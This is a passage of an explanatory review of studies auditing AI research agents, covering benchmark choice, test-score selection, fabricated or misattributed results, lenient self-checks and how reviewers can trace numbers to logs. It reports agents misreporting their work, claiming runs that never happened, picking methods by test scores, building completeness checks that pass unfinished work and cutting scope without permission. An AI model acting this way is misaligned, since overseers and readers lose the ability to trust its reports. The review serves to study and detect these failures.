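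The first test checked whether the systems chose convenient benchmarks. They had to choose four of 20 datasets, which had random names and appeared in a new order each time. Each dataset came with an invented best previous score, which was higher for easier datasets. Difficulty didn't affect Agent Laboratory's choices. In 82 per cent of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list. The AI Scientist favoured easy datasets. Those in the easiest of five difficulty levels made up 47 per cent of its choices when it could see the previous scores, and 18 per cent when it couldn't. It may have been looking for easy wins, or taken a high score as a sign of a well-established benchmark.

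To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80 or 70 per cent, so a much higher score could mean that the system had used the test answers. They found no such leakage in 20 runs of each system. But in five of its runs, the AI Scientist used only part of the supplied data or made up new data, and four of these runs reported accuracies between 97 and 100 per cent. Agent Laboratory also changed the data in two runs. Neither of its papers disclosed this, and the AI Scientist's papers sometimes omitted it too.

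To test for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid accuracy measures, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to those with many colours. Errors planted in the test labels made results look worse on one measure than on the other. A system trying to flatter its results would have reported only the better one. Agent Laboratory's choice instead depended on which measure the instructions listed first. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that measure gave the worse result. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used measures such as F1 score or training loss instead. These choices were arbitrary, but Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

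The clearest fault was selective reporting. Researchers are supposed to choose between methods using training and validation data, and to use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took sets of five completed experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the best on training and validation data became the worst on test data. If the systems had ignored the test scores, their choices would have stayed the same:

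| Share of 200 trials in which the system chose | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst on training and validation | 1% | 10% |
| AI Scientist: best on training and validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist: worst on training and validation | 0% | 49% |

The 200 trials reused 20 research projects ten times each, so they are weaker evidence than 200 separate projects would be. The shift in the AI Scientist's choices is still too large to dismiss. Training and test scores rarely conflict so strongly in real experiments, so selective reporting usually does less harm. If a system compares five equally good methods with a true accuracy of 70 per cent and independent errors, reporting the best test score would overstate accuracy on average by about half a point with 10,000 test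 examples and about 2.4 points with 500. A system that tests on a small part of the data without disclosing it therefore increases the overstatement from its selective reporting.

Someone who reads only the paper has little chance of noticing these faults. For each fault, Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor 200 projects, half of which contained it. The auditor was right 51 per cent of the time when it saw only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74 per cent when it also saw the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it raised a false alarm on 30 per cent of the projects without the fault. Some of the faults, including data leakage, were planted by hand, and natural ones may be harder to find.

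### Newer agents and more computing power

Agents from early 2026 still often ran shallow experiments. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ResearchArena, a simple scaffold that gives coding agents short guidelines and leaves the research to them. Three agents each made three attempts in each of 13 areas of computer science, producing 117 papers in total. None met the standard of a leading conference, and experimental rigour was the weakest point for every agent.

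An automated reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, slightly above the 5.42 it gave ICLR submissions by people. AI reviewers that could also inspect the code and results scored the papers 0.85 points lower. Part of that drop may come from using different reviewers, since some were far harsher than others. Zhang and colleagues then compared every paper with its files themselves. They called an experiment underpowered if it was too limited to support its conclusions, for example because it used one small dataset, one model size or one seed:

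| Agent and model | Average running time | Experiments planned | Underpowered papers | Papers that departed from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 13.0 hours | 10.6 | 26% | 18% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 6.8 hours | 5.7 | 41% | 21% |
| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 4.1 hours | 13.2 | 82% | 33% |

The agent that ran longest had the fewest underpowered papers, so long runs and shallow experiments don't necessarily go together. But the agents used different models, which could explain the difference. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time on them, with about 19 minutes of total running time per planned experiment, compared with more than 70 for each of the others. Codex planned far fewer and often presented its work as a pilot study, which was more honest, but it still had too little evidence.

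Agents that ran each experiment with only one seed may have been following their instructions. The planning guidelines called for a fixed seed, the same one for every method, although other parts of the guidelines mentioned several seeds. The AI reviewers, however, had instructions to check for results from multiple seeds.

All three agents tended to compare their work with older methods, even though their instructions called for at least one strong or recent baseline. They did this even when their papers discussed newer methods, perhaps because those were harder to run.

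To test whether a lack of computing power was holding the agents back, Zhang and colleagues repeated the runs in the eight areas that needed GPUs, using eight H100s instead of one older A6000. Codex's average score from the reviewers with access to the code fell from 4.50 to 4.26. The drop is small enough to be chance, but the extra power clearly brought no general improvement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent was limited by its ability to design experiments.

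That conclusion is well supported for Codex but less so for the other agents. Codex had planned few experiments to begin with, and its papers were underpowered about equally often with graphics processors (42 per cent) and without them (40 per cent). The gap was wider for Claude Code (33 per cent with, 13 per cent without) and Kimi Code (92 per cent with, 67 per cent without). Those two agents might have gained more from faster hardware, but the rerun didn't include them.

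Lu and colleagues report the opposite result for the AI Scientist, whose papers scored higher with an automated reviewer when it could run more experiments. However, the reviewer read only the PDF, and it accepted 52 per cent of the recent conference submissions that the conference had rejected. The extra experiments may have improved the research or only made the papers look more thorough.

### Which faults are present in the first hour

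Most of these faults can enter a run before fatigue-like effects, such as a crowded context window or repeated compaction, have had time to develop:

| Fault | When it enters |
|---|---|
| Convenient or arbitrary datasets | In the AI Scientist's initial idea, or just after Agent Laboratory prepares its data |
| Arbitrary metrics | In Agent Laboratory's first plan |
| Selection by test score | The first time the system compares finished experiments, and every time after that |
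| One dataset, model size or seed | In the plan, if it asks for only one; otherwise during the experiments |
| Undisclosed changes to the data | When the agent writes or revises the code that loads the data |
| Missing baselines or ablations | In the plan, if it leaves them out; otherwise during the experiments |

The evidence is strongest for the choice of datasets. In a pilot study, Luo and colleagues found that Agent Laboratory never changed its datasets later in a run, so they stopped the main test runs once it had chosen them. The fault appeared in these runs even though they never reached the experiments.

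A fault that is present from the start can still do more damage in a longer run. When a system selects methods by test score, picking the best of 50 equally good methods overstates the result by nearly twice as much as picking the best of five, even though the selection procedure is the same.

Faults that first appear during the experiments aren't necessarily signs of degradation either. Kimi Code's plans were often too ambitious for the work it went on to do, so bad planning probably explains some of its missing experiments. To look for degradation, a reviewer can compare the number of seeds, datasets and baselines in early and late experiments that have similar aims and come from the same run. A fall from five seeds to one would be a warning sign, unless the agent was running out of money or time. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report such a comparison, so their results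 show that agents often do shallow experiments, but not that the experiments get shallower as a run goes on.

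## Invented results and errors that later steps build on

A shallow experiment did at least take place. Some AI-written papers also report results that no experiment produced, or describe experiments that differ from the ones that ran. People often call all of this fabrication, but the word covers four separate problems:

| In the report | How it can arise | What the files show |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers for experiments that never ran | The agent writes from the plan, or from a summary that lists planned runs as finished | No log or output file for those runs |
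| Placeholder or simulated data presented as real | The agent creates stand-in data to get the code working and never replaces them | Code that generates the data, or falls back on generated data when a download fails |
| A method that the code does not contain | The agent changes the method while coding but describes the original plan | No code for the component, or code that never runs |
| A true number with a false meaning | The agent copies a number without checking which run or statistic it belongs to | The same number under a different label |

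*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that claimed ten seeds when only nine had run. Another reported 400 training epochs, or passes through the data, when the logs showed 320. A third described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied. Writing from the plan instead of the logs would explain all three, since a plan would still list ten seeds after one run crashed. These descriptions are close to what happened, so a reader is unlikely to question them.

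Programmers often use placeholder data to check that their code runs. This does harm only if the agent still uses the placeholder data when measuring its results and doesn't disclose this in its report. Compaction can make that more likely, because a summary may record that the data loaded and training worked, but not that the data were random.

The log of opened files can help find the cause of an invented result. If an agent read its plan and notes but none of the output files before writing the results section, it was probably reporting what it had planned to do.

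### How *Into the Unknown* checked for integrity

The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied came from a benchmark presented in *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026). Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. One task was to find how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate before its output fails.

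Each of the nine agents attempted all 15 tasks, which gave 135 submissions. Each agent started with the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed specification, and had internet access and no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the scaffold could relaunch it for up to five rounds, until the agent judged its work complete. Each agent had to submit a paper, the code and the logs.

A judge built on GPT-6 Astra then inspected each submission. It answered detailed questions on three conditions:

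- integrity, such as whether the reported numbers trace back to the logs and the code matches the described method
- completeness, meaning whether all the required files and records are there
- sufficiency, meaning whether the work meets the scientist's standard

Claude Opus 5 drafted the questions and the specifications, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. The specifications stated the rules of conduct, so no agent failed because of a hidden rule. The judge graded every submission four times. A submission passed an item if at least three gradings passed it, and it had to pass every item to meet the condition.

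Passing every item is a strict standard, since each submission had about 18 integrity items on average. An agent with a 98 per cent chance of passing each item independently would pass them all only about 70 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore also reported how many submissions passed at least 90 per cent of the items. GPT-6 Astra met this lower threshold in 87 per cent of its submissions, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each met it in 60 per cent. The other six agents still had no submissions that passed.

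### Results by agent and type of failure

No submission met all three conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 submissions had each of the three most common failures. One submission can appear in several columns.

| Agent | Failed the integrity check | Paper and code differed | Numbers contradicted the records | Claimed work not done | Median hours |
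|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 7.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 19.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 15 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 13.9 |
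| All | 114 | 90 | 85 | 68 | |

The judge also found that 23 submissions had used test data during development, 21 made misleading comparisons or drew misleading conclusions, and 15 misreported a baseline's results. Only two, one from Kimi K3 and one from GLM-5.3, presented results typed directly into a program as if the program had computed them.

No submission met the scientist's standard. Only one, from GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and it also passed the integrity check. Required records, such as a plan dated before the evaluation or training logs for every seed, were missing or inadequate in 128 submissions. Gaps like these can make a true claim impossible to confirm. Separately, 83 submissions missed the scientific targets.

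Lee and colleagues describe the 114 failing submissions as "not honest", but the check can't establish intent. A paper that lists ten seeds when the experiment used nine fails just as one with an invented dataset does.

The total also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions under the same rules. It passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed six. Both judges found the OpenAI agents' submissions the cleanest, which matters because the original judge was an OpenAI model and had graded its own model's work. The scientists agreed with the original judge in all 41 cases on whether a paper had achieved the proposed goal, but they weren't judging whether the numbers were genuine, so their verdicts don't settle which judge is right about integrity.

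### Numbers copied from the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also broke the original judge's verdicts down by item. Items about whether the paper matched the code failed 52 per cent of the time, those about tracing numbers 38 per cent, and those about hard-coded values only 1 per cent.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then examined 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results. They traced 158 of the results to the right source. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files only with a different meaning, and six did not appear at all. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimated that about 81 per cent of unsupported numbers appeared in the files with a different meaning.

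One paper reported the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 (a measure of how closely a quantum state matches its target) as the new method's result. Another reported a standard deviation from a different experiment as the new method's error. Some papers reported a single seed's result as an average over several seeds.

The 81 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because numbers can match by accident. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also created false values by slightly changing the last digits of real ones. About 88 per cent of these matched some number in the agent's files, or 72 per cent excluding bulk data, so an invented number would usually seem to have a source too. One paper gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of quantum operations. This matched a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds, which is unlikely to be where the agent got the number.

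The fidelity score is a more convincing case of misattribution because the number came from the same measurement on a different method. Such cases show that agents sometimes attach real results to the wrong experiment, but not how often they do this compared with inventing a number.

### What has changed since MLR-Bench

*MLR-Bench* (2025) tested agents on open-ended machine-learning research. Its instructions were not to use synthetic results or generate fake data, and to use a subset of any dataset that was too large. Lee and colleagues report that coding agents still produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80 per cent of the tasks examined.

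The 84 per cent failure rate in *Into the Unknown* cannot be compared directly with the MLR-Bench figure to judge whether systems have improved, because the two used different tasks and measured different things. The MLR-Bench figure counts invented and invalid results together, while a submission to *Into the Unknown* could fail because of a single wrong detail about its training.

*Into the Unknown* gives better evidence of change because it tested successive models on the same tasks with the same judge. Between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, submissions with figures that contradicted the records fell from 14 to five, and submissions claiming work that had not been done fell from 11 to two. GPT-6 Astra failed the integrity check on four tasks, compared with nine for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models reported their work more accurately, although none of their papers met the scientists' standard.

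### Tracing a headline number to its source

Suppose the abstract of a report claims that a new method cuts prediction error by 40 per cent, averaged over five seeds. A reviewer can follow the claim back through the files:

| Where the reviewer looks | What is there | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Results table | Baseline error 0.050, new method 0.030 | The arithmetic is right |
| Output files for the new method | Four errors: 0.0298, 0.0405, 0.0431 and 0.0467 | The table gives the best seed, not the average, which is 0.040 |
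| Run log | The fifth seed ran out of memory during training | The report's five seeds come from the plan |
| Code that made the table | It takes the lowest error for the new method and the average for the baseline | The comparison was unfair, and the fair figure is a 20 per cent reduction |

The 0.030 figure is a real result but is described incorrectly, and one of the five seeds never produced a result. The reviewer still has to confirm that the code used the new method's defining component in these runs and tested both methods on the same data. Rerunning one seed would show whether the code produces the saved output. Even the 20 per cent reduction could be due to chance, because errors ranged from 0.030 to 0.047 across the four seeds that produced results.

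Searching a submission's files for a reported number is not always enough to show where it came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched one submission for the source of a result reported as 0.1000 and found the value in 24 places, the closest match being a configuration setting. By contrast, a reported entropy of 0.8749 bits matched a value of 0.87487 in a field named "half_chain_entropy_bits", which is good evidence of its source.

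Alfaqeeh and colleagues automated this kind of comparison. Their program looks for words near the number in the paper that also appear in the names of the field and file containing the matching value. It also tests nearby false values, and certifies the number only if none of them matches as well. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 results it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were also correct, so an uncertified number needs further checking and shouldn't count as false. A language model given the same evidence recognised nearly all the correctly sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 with the wrong source.

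A reviewer should also trace some numbers from the body of the paper. The original judge had only two or three items about tracing numbers for each submission, and Claude Opus 5.5 did well on them. But the program certified only 14 per cent of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 76 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 63 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 reported its main results carefully and the rest less so.

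People also find it hard to spot planted errors without help. In an experiment in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), scientists who had only the paper and code reported 21 problems, one of which matched an error the experimenters had planted. Another group could question AI audit agents about the work, and 14 of the 33 problems it reported matched a planted error.

### How a wrong result becomes a premise

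An error does more damage when later steps treat it as fact. Mukherjee (2026) reported one such case for BioPharma Dive in September, in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*. An AI chemistry agent made a small mistake about whether a molecule had a known hepatobiliary side effect (one affecting the liver, gallbladder or bile ducts) and kept going. Mukherjee is concerned about what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision.

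Suppose an agent searches one database for reports that a molecule damages the liver and notes that it found none. A later summary shortens this to "no liver risk". The agent then ranks the molecule above safer ones, leaves out a liver test and designs variants that keep the harmful part of the structure. Each of these decisions could be reasonable if the summary were true, so a reviewer has to check the original search to find the error.

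A laboratory test might expose a harmful molecule that the agent had kept. A wrongly recorded side effect may be even harder to discover if it leads the agent to drop the molecule, because nobody will test it and no later result can contradict the record.

Other drug-discovery systems have the same problem. *Large Language Model Agent for Modular Task Execution in Drug Discovery* describes AgentD, which predicts a molecule's properties, identifies its weaknesses and redesigns it. A wrong prediction can lead AgentD to fix the wrong weakness. Its developers therefore judge its results over groups of molecules, which makes sense for building a pool of candidates but doesn't make the result for any single molecule more reliable. *Mozi* (2026) gives the example of an agent that starts with the wrong protein variant, which could make hours of later computing scientifically worthless.

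*TxBench-PP* (2026) reports a case in which an agent analysed a CRISPR screen, which disables genes to find out which ones cells need. The guide molecules that direct the cuts sometimes match several places in the genome, and the agent didn't remove those guides before calculating a score for each gene. As a result, its list of essential genes contained many false hits from families of similar genes. Nothing in the list would reveal what had gone wrong when a later step used it.

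Reviewers for *TxBench-PP* examined 1,834 failed runs. Of the scientific errors they could identify, 71 per cent concerned the method or the choice of cutoffs. This suggests that many faulty premises in drug research come from weak domain knowledge or judgment, and that a system with accurate memory would still carry them into later steps.

A faulty check can also let an error carry into later steps. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then built a completeness check from the script's list instead of the plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started, and the agent relied on that result in later reviews. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 agent runs by hand and found similarly lenient self-checks in 58. In 34, the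 agent recognised an unmet requirement but documented it or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission.

To find the origin of an inherited error, a reviewer can look for the critical step, which *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) defines as the earliest step where a correct action would have saved the run, assuming that everything after it went well. This step often comes well before the first visible problem. *TrajAudit* (2026) tested automatic diagnosis on coding agents and located the critical step in only 19 to 26 per cent of cases when it fell in the first fifth of the run, compared with 54 to 57 per cent when it fell near the middle. The diagnostic program often picked the later step at which an early mistake became obvious.

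Once the reviewer has found the critical step, everything that depends on it needs redoing. *DiscoveryAgent* describes doing this after its system gained access to test data. The team restored the saved state from the end of round five, tightened the restrictions and continued from round six.

### Does fabrication increase as runs get longer?

In *Into the Unknown*, submissions that passed the integrity check took a median of 2.3 hours, while those that failed took a median of 9.2 hours. But the slowest agents were also among the weakest. When Lee and colleagues compared different agents on the same task, the agent that ran longer scored lower on integrity more often than it scored higher, by about 31 percentage points. When they compared the same agent's runs on different tasks, the difference shrank to about two points, with a 95 per cent interval from 20 points in one direction to 18 in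 the other.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues reached a similar result with a regression. Before adjustment, doubling the running time was associated with a drop of about 3.6 percentage points in the share of integrity items passed. Adjusting for the agent and the task reduced the drop to about 0.4 points, and the data were consistent with anything from a two-point drop to a one-point rise. They conclude that integrity depends on the agent and not on how long it runs.

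That conclusion goes further than the data allow. The adjustment removes the average difficulty of each task, but a task can be unusually hard for one agent. A difficult run may take longer and make the agent more likely to claim work it hasn't done. Extra checking also takes time, but it should make the report more accurate. These effects could cancel out and hide a real effect of length. None of this evidence separates run length from task difficulty, so it doesn't show whether fabrication becomes more frequent as a run goes on.

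Studies of where errors begin don't settle the question either. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) found that in 68 per cent of 116 research runs with errors, the first error came at the first use of a tool. Those runs went wrong before a long history could have affected them, although the order in which the scaffold made agents work may partly explain the figure. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that first errors in failed runs clustered near the beginning and the end. The late cluster could reflect a long history or the difficulty of writing the final answer. Both studies counted errors of all kinds, not just invented results.

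Longer runs can also fail an integrity check more often simply because they produce more claims, even if each claim is as likely to be true as in a short run. A fair test would run the same agent on the same task several times with randomly assigned time limits, then compare the number of false claims per hundred claims made.

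## Telling lost coherence from other causes

The same failure can have very different causes. An agent that trains a network at the wrong learning rate may have lost the planned value during compaction, or it may have had the value in view and picked a faster one. A better memory would help only if the agent had lost the value. Four questions help to separate such cases:

- Does the failure also occur in short runs?
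- Was the missing information still available to the agent?
- Does restoring the information remove the failure?
- Does the failure persist across models and scaffolds?

### How to answer the four questions

The easiest thing to check is whether the model had the information it needed, because this requires no new runs. The reviewer finds the step where the work went wrong and reconstructs the model's input at that step from the last summary, the messages since then and the files the agent had opened. If the input lacked the information, the agent had lost track of it, even if a copy remained on disk. If the input contained it, the cause is still uncertain, because a model can reason less well with a long input even when it can find everything in it.

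A reviewer can determine whether lost coherence caused a failure by having a fresh session attempt the same step from an accurate summary. A fair comparison of whole runs uses the failure rate per step, on steps of similar difficulty.

To test whether missing information caused a failure, the reviewer copies the run's saved state from just before the failure and continues it several times, restoring the information in half of the continuations. Suppose the plan set a learning rate of 0.001, the summary omitted it, and the agent used 0.01. If the agent repeats the mistake in eight of ten continuations without the plan and two of ten with it, a gap that large would occur only about 2 per cent of the time if restoring the plan made no difference. A single successful replay would be weak evidence, since the agent might have chosen the right rate without the plan.

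The reviewer gets a cleaner test by restoring the whole original plan without comment than by telling the agent to check its learning rate, because that instruction also points to the mistake.

Comparing models and scaffolds works best when only one of them changes at a time. If one model fails in the same way across scaffolds and other models do not, the model is the likelier cause. If different models fail in the same way in only one scaffold, its memory or tools are the likelier cause. A failure that appears in every combination may come from a weakness that all the models share or from instructions that every run received.

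### Evidence ignored within a few dozen model calls

Some failures occur even in short runs. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight domains, mostly in chemistry and materials science. Agents had only 20 to 40 model calls per task. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents.

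The study used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B) in two scaffolds. In one, called ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning along with its actions, and in the other it calls tools through a structured interface. In a statistical analysis of which runs succeeded, the models' reasoning ability, measured with separate questions in each domain, accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation. The domain and breadth of the task accounted for 30.1 per cent, and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the model determines how well an agent does and that better scaffolds alone can't repair its reasoning.

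The two scaffolds were nearly alike. Both kept the history as one growing list, and neither wrote summaries, retrieved notes or used subagents. The 1.5 per cent of variation attributed to the scaffold therefore shows only that the choice between these two simple designs hardly mattered. It doesn't measure the effect of a memory system, which would have been of little use in so few calls.

Ríos-García and colleagues also studied how the agents reasoned, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the steps of a sample of ReAct runs. In a check of 25 runs, its labels agreed with human ones 95.7 per cent of the time. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the analysis covered 619 runs. The agent ignored evidence at least once in 68 per cent of them, made an untested claim in 53 per cent, and revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26 per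 cent.

One agent had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It simulated the spectrum of its candidate, an isopropyl ester, and got a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. The agent wrote that the molecule therefore wasn't an isopropyl ester. Two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester anyway. It had not lost track of the contradictory result but dismissed it on the grounds that simulations can contain errors.

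The 68 per cent figure is the share of runs in which agents ignored evidence, not the share in which they got the wrong answer. Agents ignored evidence most often on tasks with a known procedure (82 per cent of runs), and they also succeeded most often on those tasks. On tasks that required hypotheses, they ignored evidence in 60 per cent of runs. Some of the ignored evidence was probably unimportant.

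In a further experiment, similar to a restoration test, the team started new runs with steps copied from earlier successful ones. On procedural tasks, one or two correct steps were enough to raise the success rate. On spectroscopy, ion identification and chemical synthesis planning, success rose only when the copied steps reached to within one or two steps of the end. A lack of information at the outset is therefore an unlikely cause of these failures. But the agents hadn't forgotten anything before the steps were supplied, so the experiment can't show how much restored information would help after two days of work.

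All three models were old by late 2026, so the exact percentages probably don't apply to current ones. Science News also describes doubts about whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and others found that models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still give correct answers. A log entry that mentions the plan is therefore good evidence that the agent had it, but the agent's stated reason for departing from it is weaker evidence of the real cause.

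### AutoResearchEval's 800 runs

AutoResearchEval, released in August 2026, tested newer models on longer tasks. Fei, Liu and colleagues built its 100 tasks from published papers in seven fields of science (*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, 2026). In 70 tasks, the agent received the background and an unresolved question, but not the paper's findings, and had no score to guide it. The other 30 had a measurable target, such as the best published result.

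Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task once, with a limit of four hours. The 800 runs averaged 92 steps. Six of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ran in Claude Code, while GPT-5-mini ran in Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Gemini CLI.

Experts read complete runs and sorted the failures into 45 patterns with four root causes. A judge built on Claude Opus 5 then inspected the logs, code, data and report of every run. Counting each pattern at most once per run, it found 12,712 instances, or about 16 per run:

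| Root cause | Share of instances | Typical patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding and faithfulness | 31.0% | The code doesn't match the described method; no run supports a claim |
| Cognitive depth and adaptability | 27.6% | The agent considers too few hypotheses; it leaves a known flaw uncorrected |
| Scientific integrity and alignment | 33.5% | The agent overclaims; it tests a method on data built to favour it; its goal drifts |
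| Engineering robustness | 7.9% | Code crashes; an early error spreads through later work |

In the most common pattern, present in 82.5 per cent of runs, the agent wrote down a serious flaw and reported its conclusion anyway. One agent, studying how to forecast the energy demand of heating and cooling systems, reported in its abstract that a simple model had beaten a neural network by 22.4 per cent. But the network had barely learned anything. It explained about 8 per cent of the variation in demand, and the agent had noted that more than 60 per cent was typical. In its own review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", yet it neither retrained the network nor changed the abstract. Forgetting can't explain this, since the claim and the criticism were in the same report.

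The prompt probably raised the 82.5 per cent figure. Agents had to finish by adding a peer review that named the weakest point in their argument. They also had to hedge their conclusion if the evidence was weak, but they did not have to redo an experiment they had found faulty in the review, so an agent could follow the prompt closely and still report a flaw it had not corrected.

Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest rate, at 60 per cent, but it may have written down fewer flaws rather than corrected more of them. It omitted critical limitations in 79 of its 100 runs, more than any other model.

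### Goal drift and error propagation

The judge found clear goal drift, a gradual departure from the original objective, in 62 runs (7.8 per cent), and qualified signs of it in another 57. Qwen3.7-Max produced 21 of the 62 clear cases. The judge also found clear error propagation, in which a small early mistake spreads through later work, in 190 runs (23.8 per cent), and qualified signs of it in another 134.

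Neither pattern has to involve forgetting. Fei and colleagues illustrate goal drift with a Qwen run that simulated how people and AI might share the work of processing archives. The agent got a usable result, decided that its measure of success was flawed, and wrote a second simulation with a better one. The new simulation was too slow, and the run ended after about 27 minutes, before the agent had submitted anything. It had kept trying to improve its answer when it should have submitted one. Fei and colleagues also say that drift was rare and that most of the misdirected runs had pursued the wrong question from the start.

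In one example of error propagation, an agent was comparing weather forecasts when its formula for the average error crashed. It fixed the top half of the formula but left the bottom half counting latitudes instead of longitudes. Every error came out at 1.41 times its correct size, so the main result, an error in the height of an air-pressure level, was 37.9 metres instead of about 26.9. The forecasts still ranked in the right order, which made the mistake hard to notice.

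These low counts for drift are weak evidence about runs that last for days. If the chance of drifting were the same at every step, a rate of 7.8 per cent over 92 steps would become about 58 per cent over 1,000 steps. The taxonomy also has no pattern for forgetting, so if compaction deleted a setting, the judge would probably record a mismatch between the code and the report.

### What the counts can't settle

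Fei and colleagues did not vary the length of the runs, so their counts can't show whether failures become more common over time. They also counted all failures equally, whether a missing confidence interval or an invented table of results.

A model did most of the labelling. Experts also labelled 50 of the runs, and the model's agreement with them was 0.75 for patterns and 0.83 for root causes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fei and colleagues consider the labels for cognitive depth, including those for uncorrected flaws, less reliable than the rest.

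The judge was also instructed to list 25 to 40 problems per run, and a program normally rejected any analysis with fewer than 28. After a rejection, the next attempt had to list at least five more problems than the last. A judge under those instructions will find faults even in good work. Each stage of the research also had a minimum number of problems, so comparisons between patterns are only approximate.

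Fei and colleagues attribute the underlying weakness to the models because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. Their design can't establish this, since no model ran in more than one scaffold, six of the eight combinations used Claude Code, and all the agents had to work through the same six stages. The results from Codex and Gemini CLI make a fault specific to Claude Code unlikely, but a weakness in the shared procedure would also appear in every combination. Fei and colleagues leave open whether a better scaffold could compensate.

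### Two CRUX runs that kept losing their context

The six-day CRUX runs offer a small natural comparison. A bug in their scaffold, OpenClaw, clashed with the cryptographic signatures Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning and crashed the session. The team's workaround started a new session and pointed the agent to its project files, with a short summary of the error. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that the agent lost its accumulated context at each reset. The run on detecting lost accuracy had 14 resets, about one every 10 hours, and the run on personality traits had five, about one every 29 hours.

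Both papers failed, scoring 1 and 2 out of 6, and the two runs had the same kinds of problems. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the resets made no meaningful difference. If lost context had been the main problem, the run with nearly three times as many resets should have gone clearly worse. It scored one point lower, but it also had a different question and grader.

The timing supports their conclusion for one of the biggest mistakes. The personality agent abandoned its alternative methods after about five hours. If resets came at random times, there was an 84 per cent chance that none had happened by then. But the detector agent took until hour 14 to reject all six of its approaches, and on the same assumption, the chance of no reset by then was only about 26 per cent.

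Still, two runs are weak evidence. Both scores were near the bottom of the scale, which left little room for resets to lower them. Both runs had resets, and the agents' files survived every one, so the comparison is about losing the conversation, not the files. It is modest evidence against lost context as the main cause of the weak research, and we can learn almost nothing from it about smaller failures, such as the overlong papers. Checking whether the agents began to break rules soon after a reset would be more informative.

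### Verdicts on six failures

Applied to the failures described so far, the four questions give these answers:

| Failure | In short runs? | Information available? | Does restoring it help? | Across models and scaffolds? | Most likely cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten settings | Little evidence | Often on disk but unopened | Probably | Losses vary by model | Lost coherence | Fairly high |
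| Replaced methods | Yes | Usually | Untested | Yes | Poor judgment when the work gets difficult | Moderate |
| Early settling | Yes | Mostly | Unclear | Yes, at varying rates | Poor judgment or limited creativity | Moderate |
| Repetition | Yes, between separate runs | Varies | Untested | Varies by model | Few distinct ideas, with lost coherence in some runs | Low |
| Weak experiments | Yes, often from the first plan | Yes | Not in the one rerun that tried it | Yes | Poor judgment about experimental design | High |
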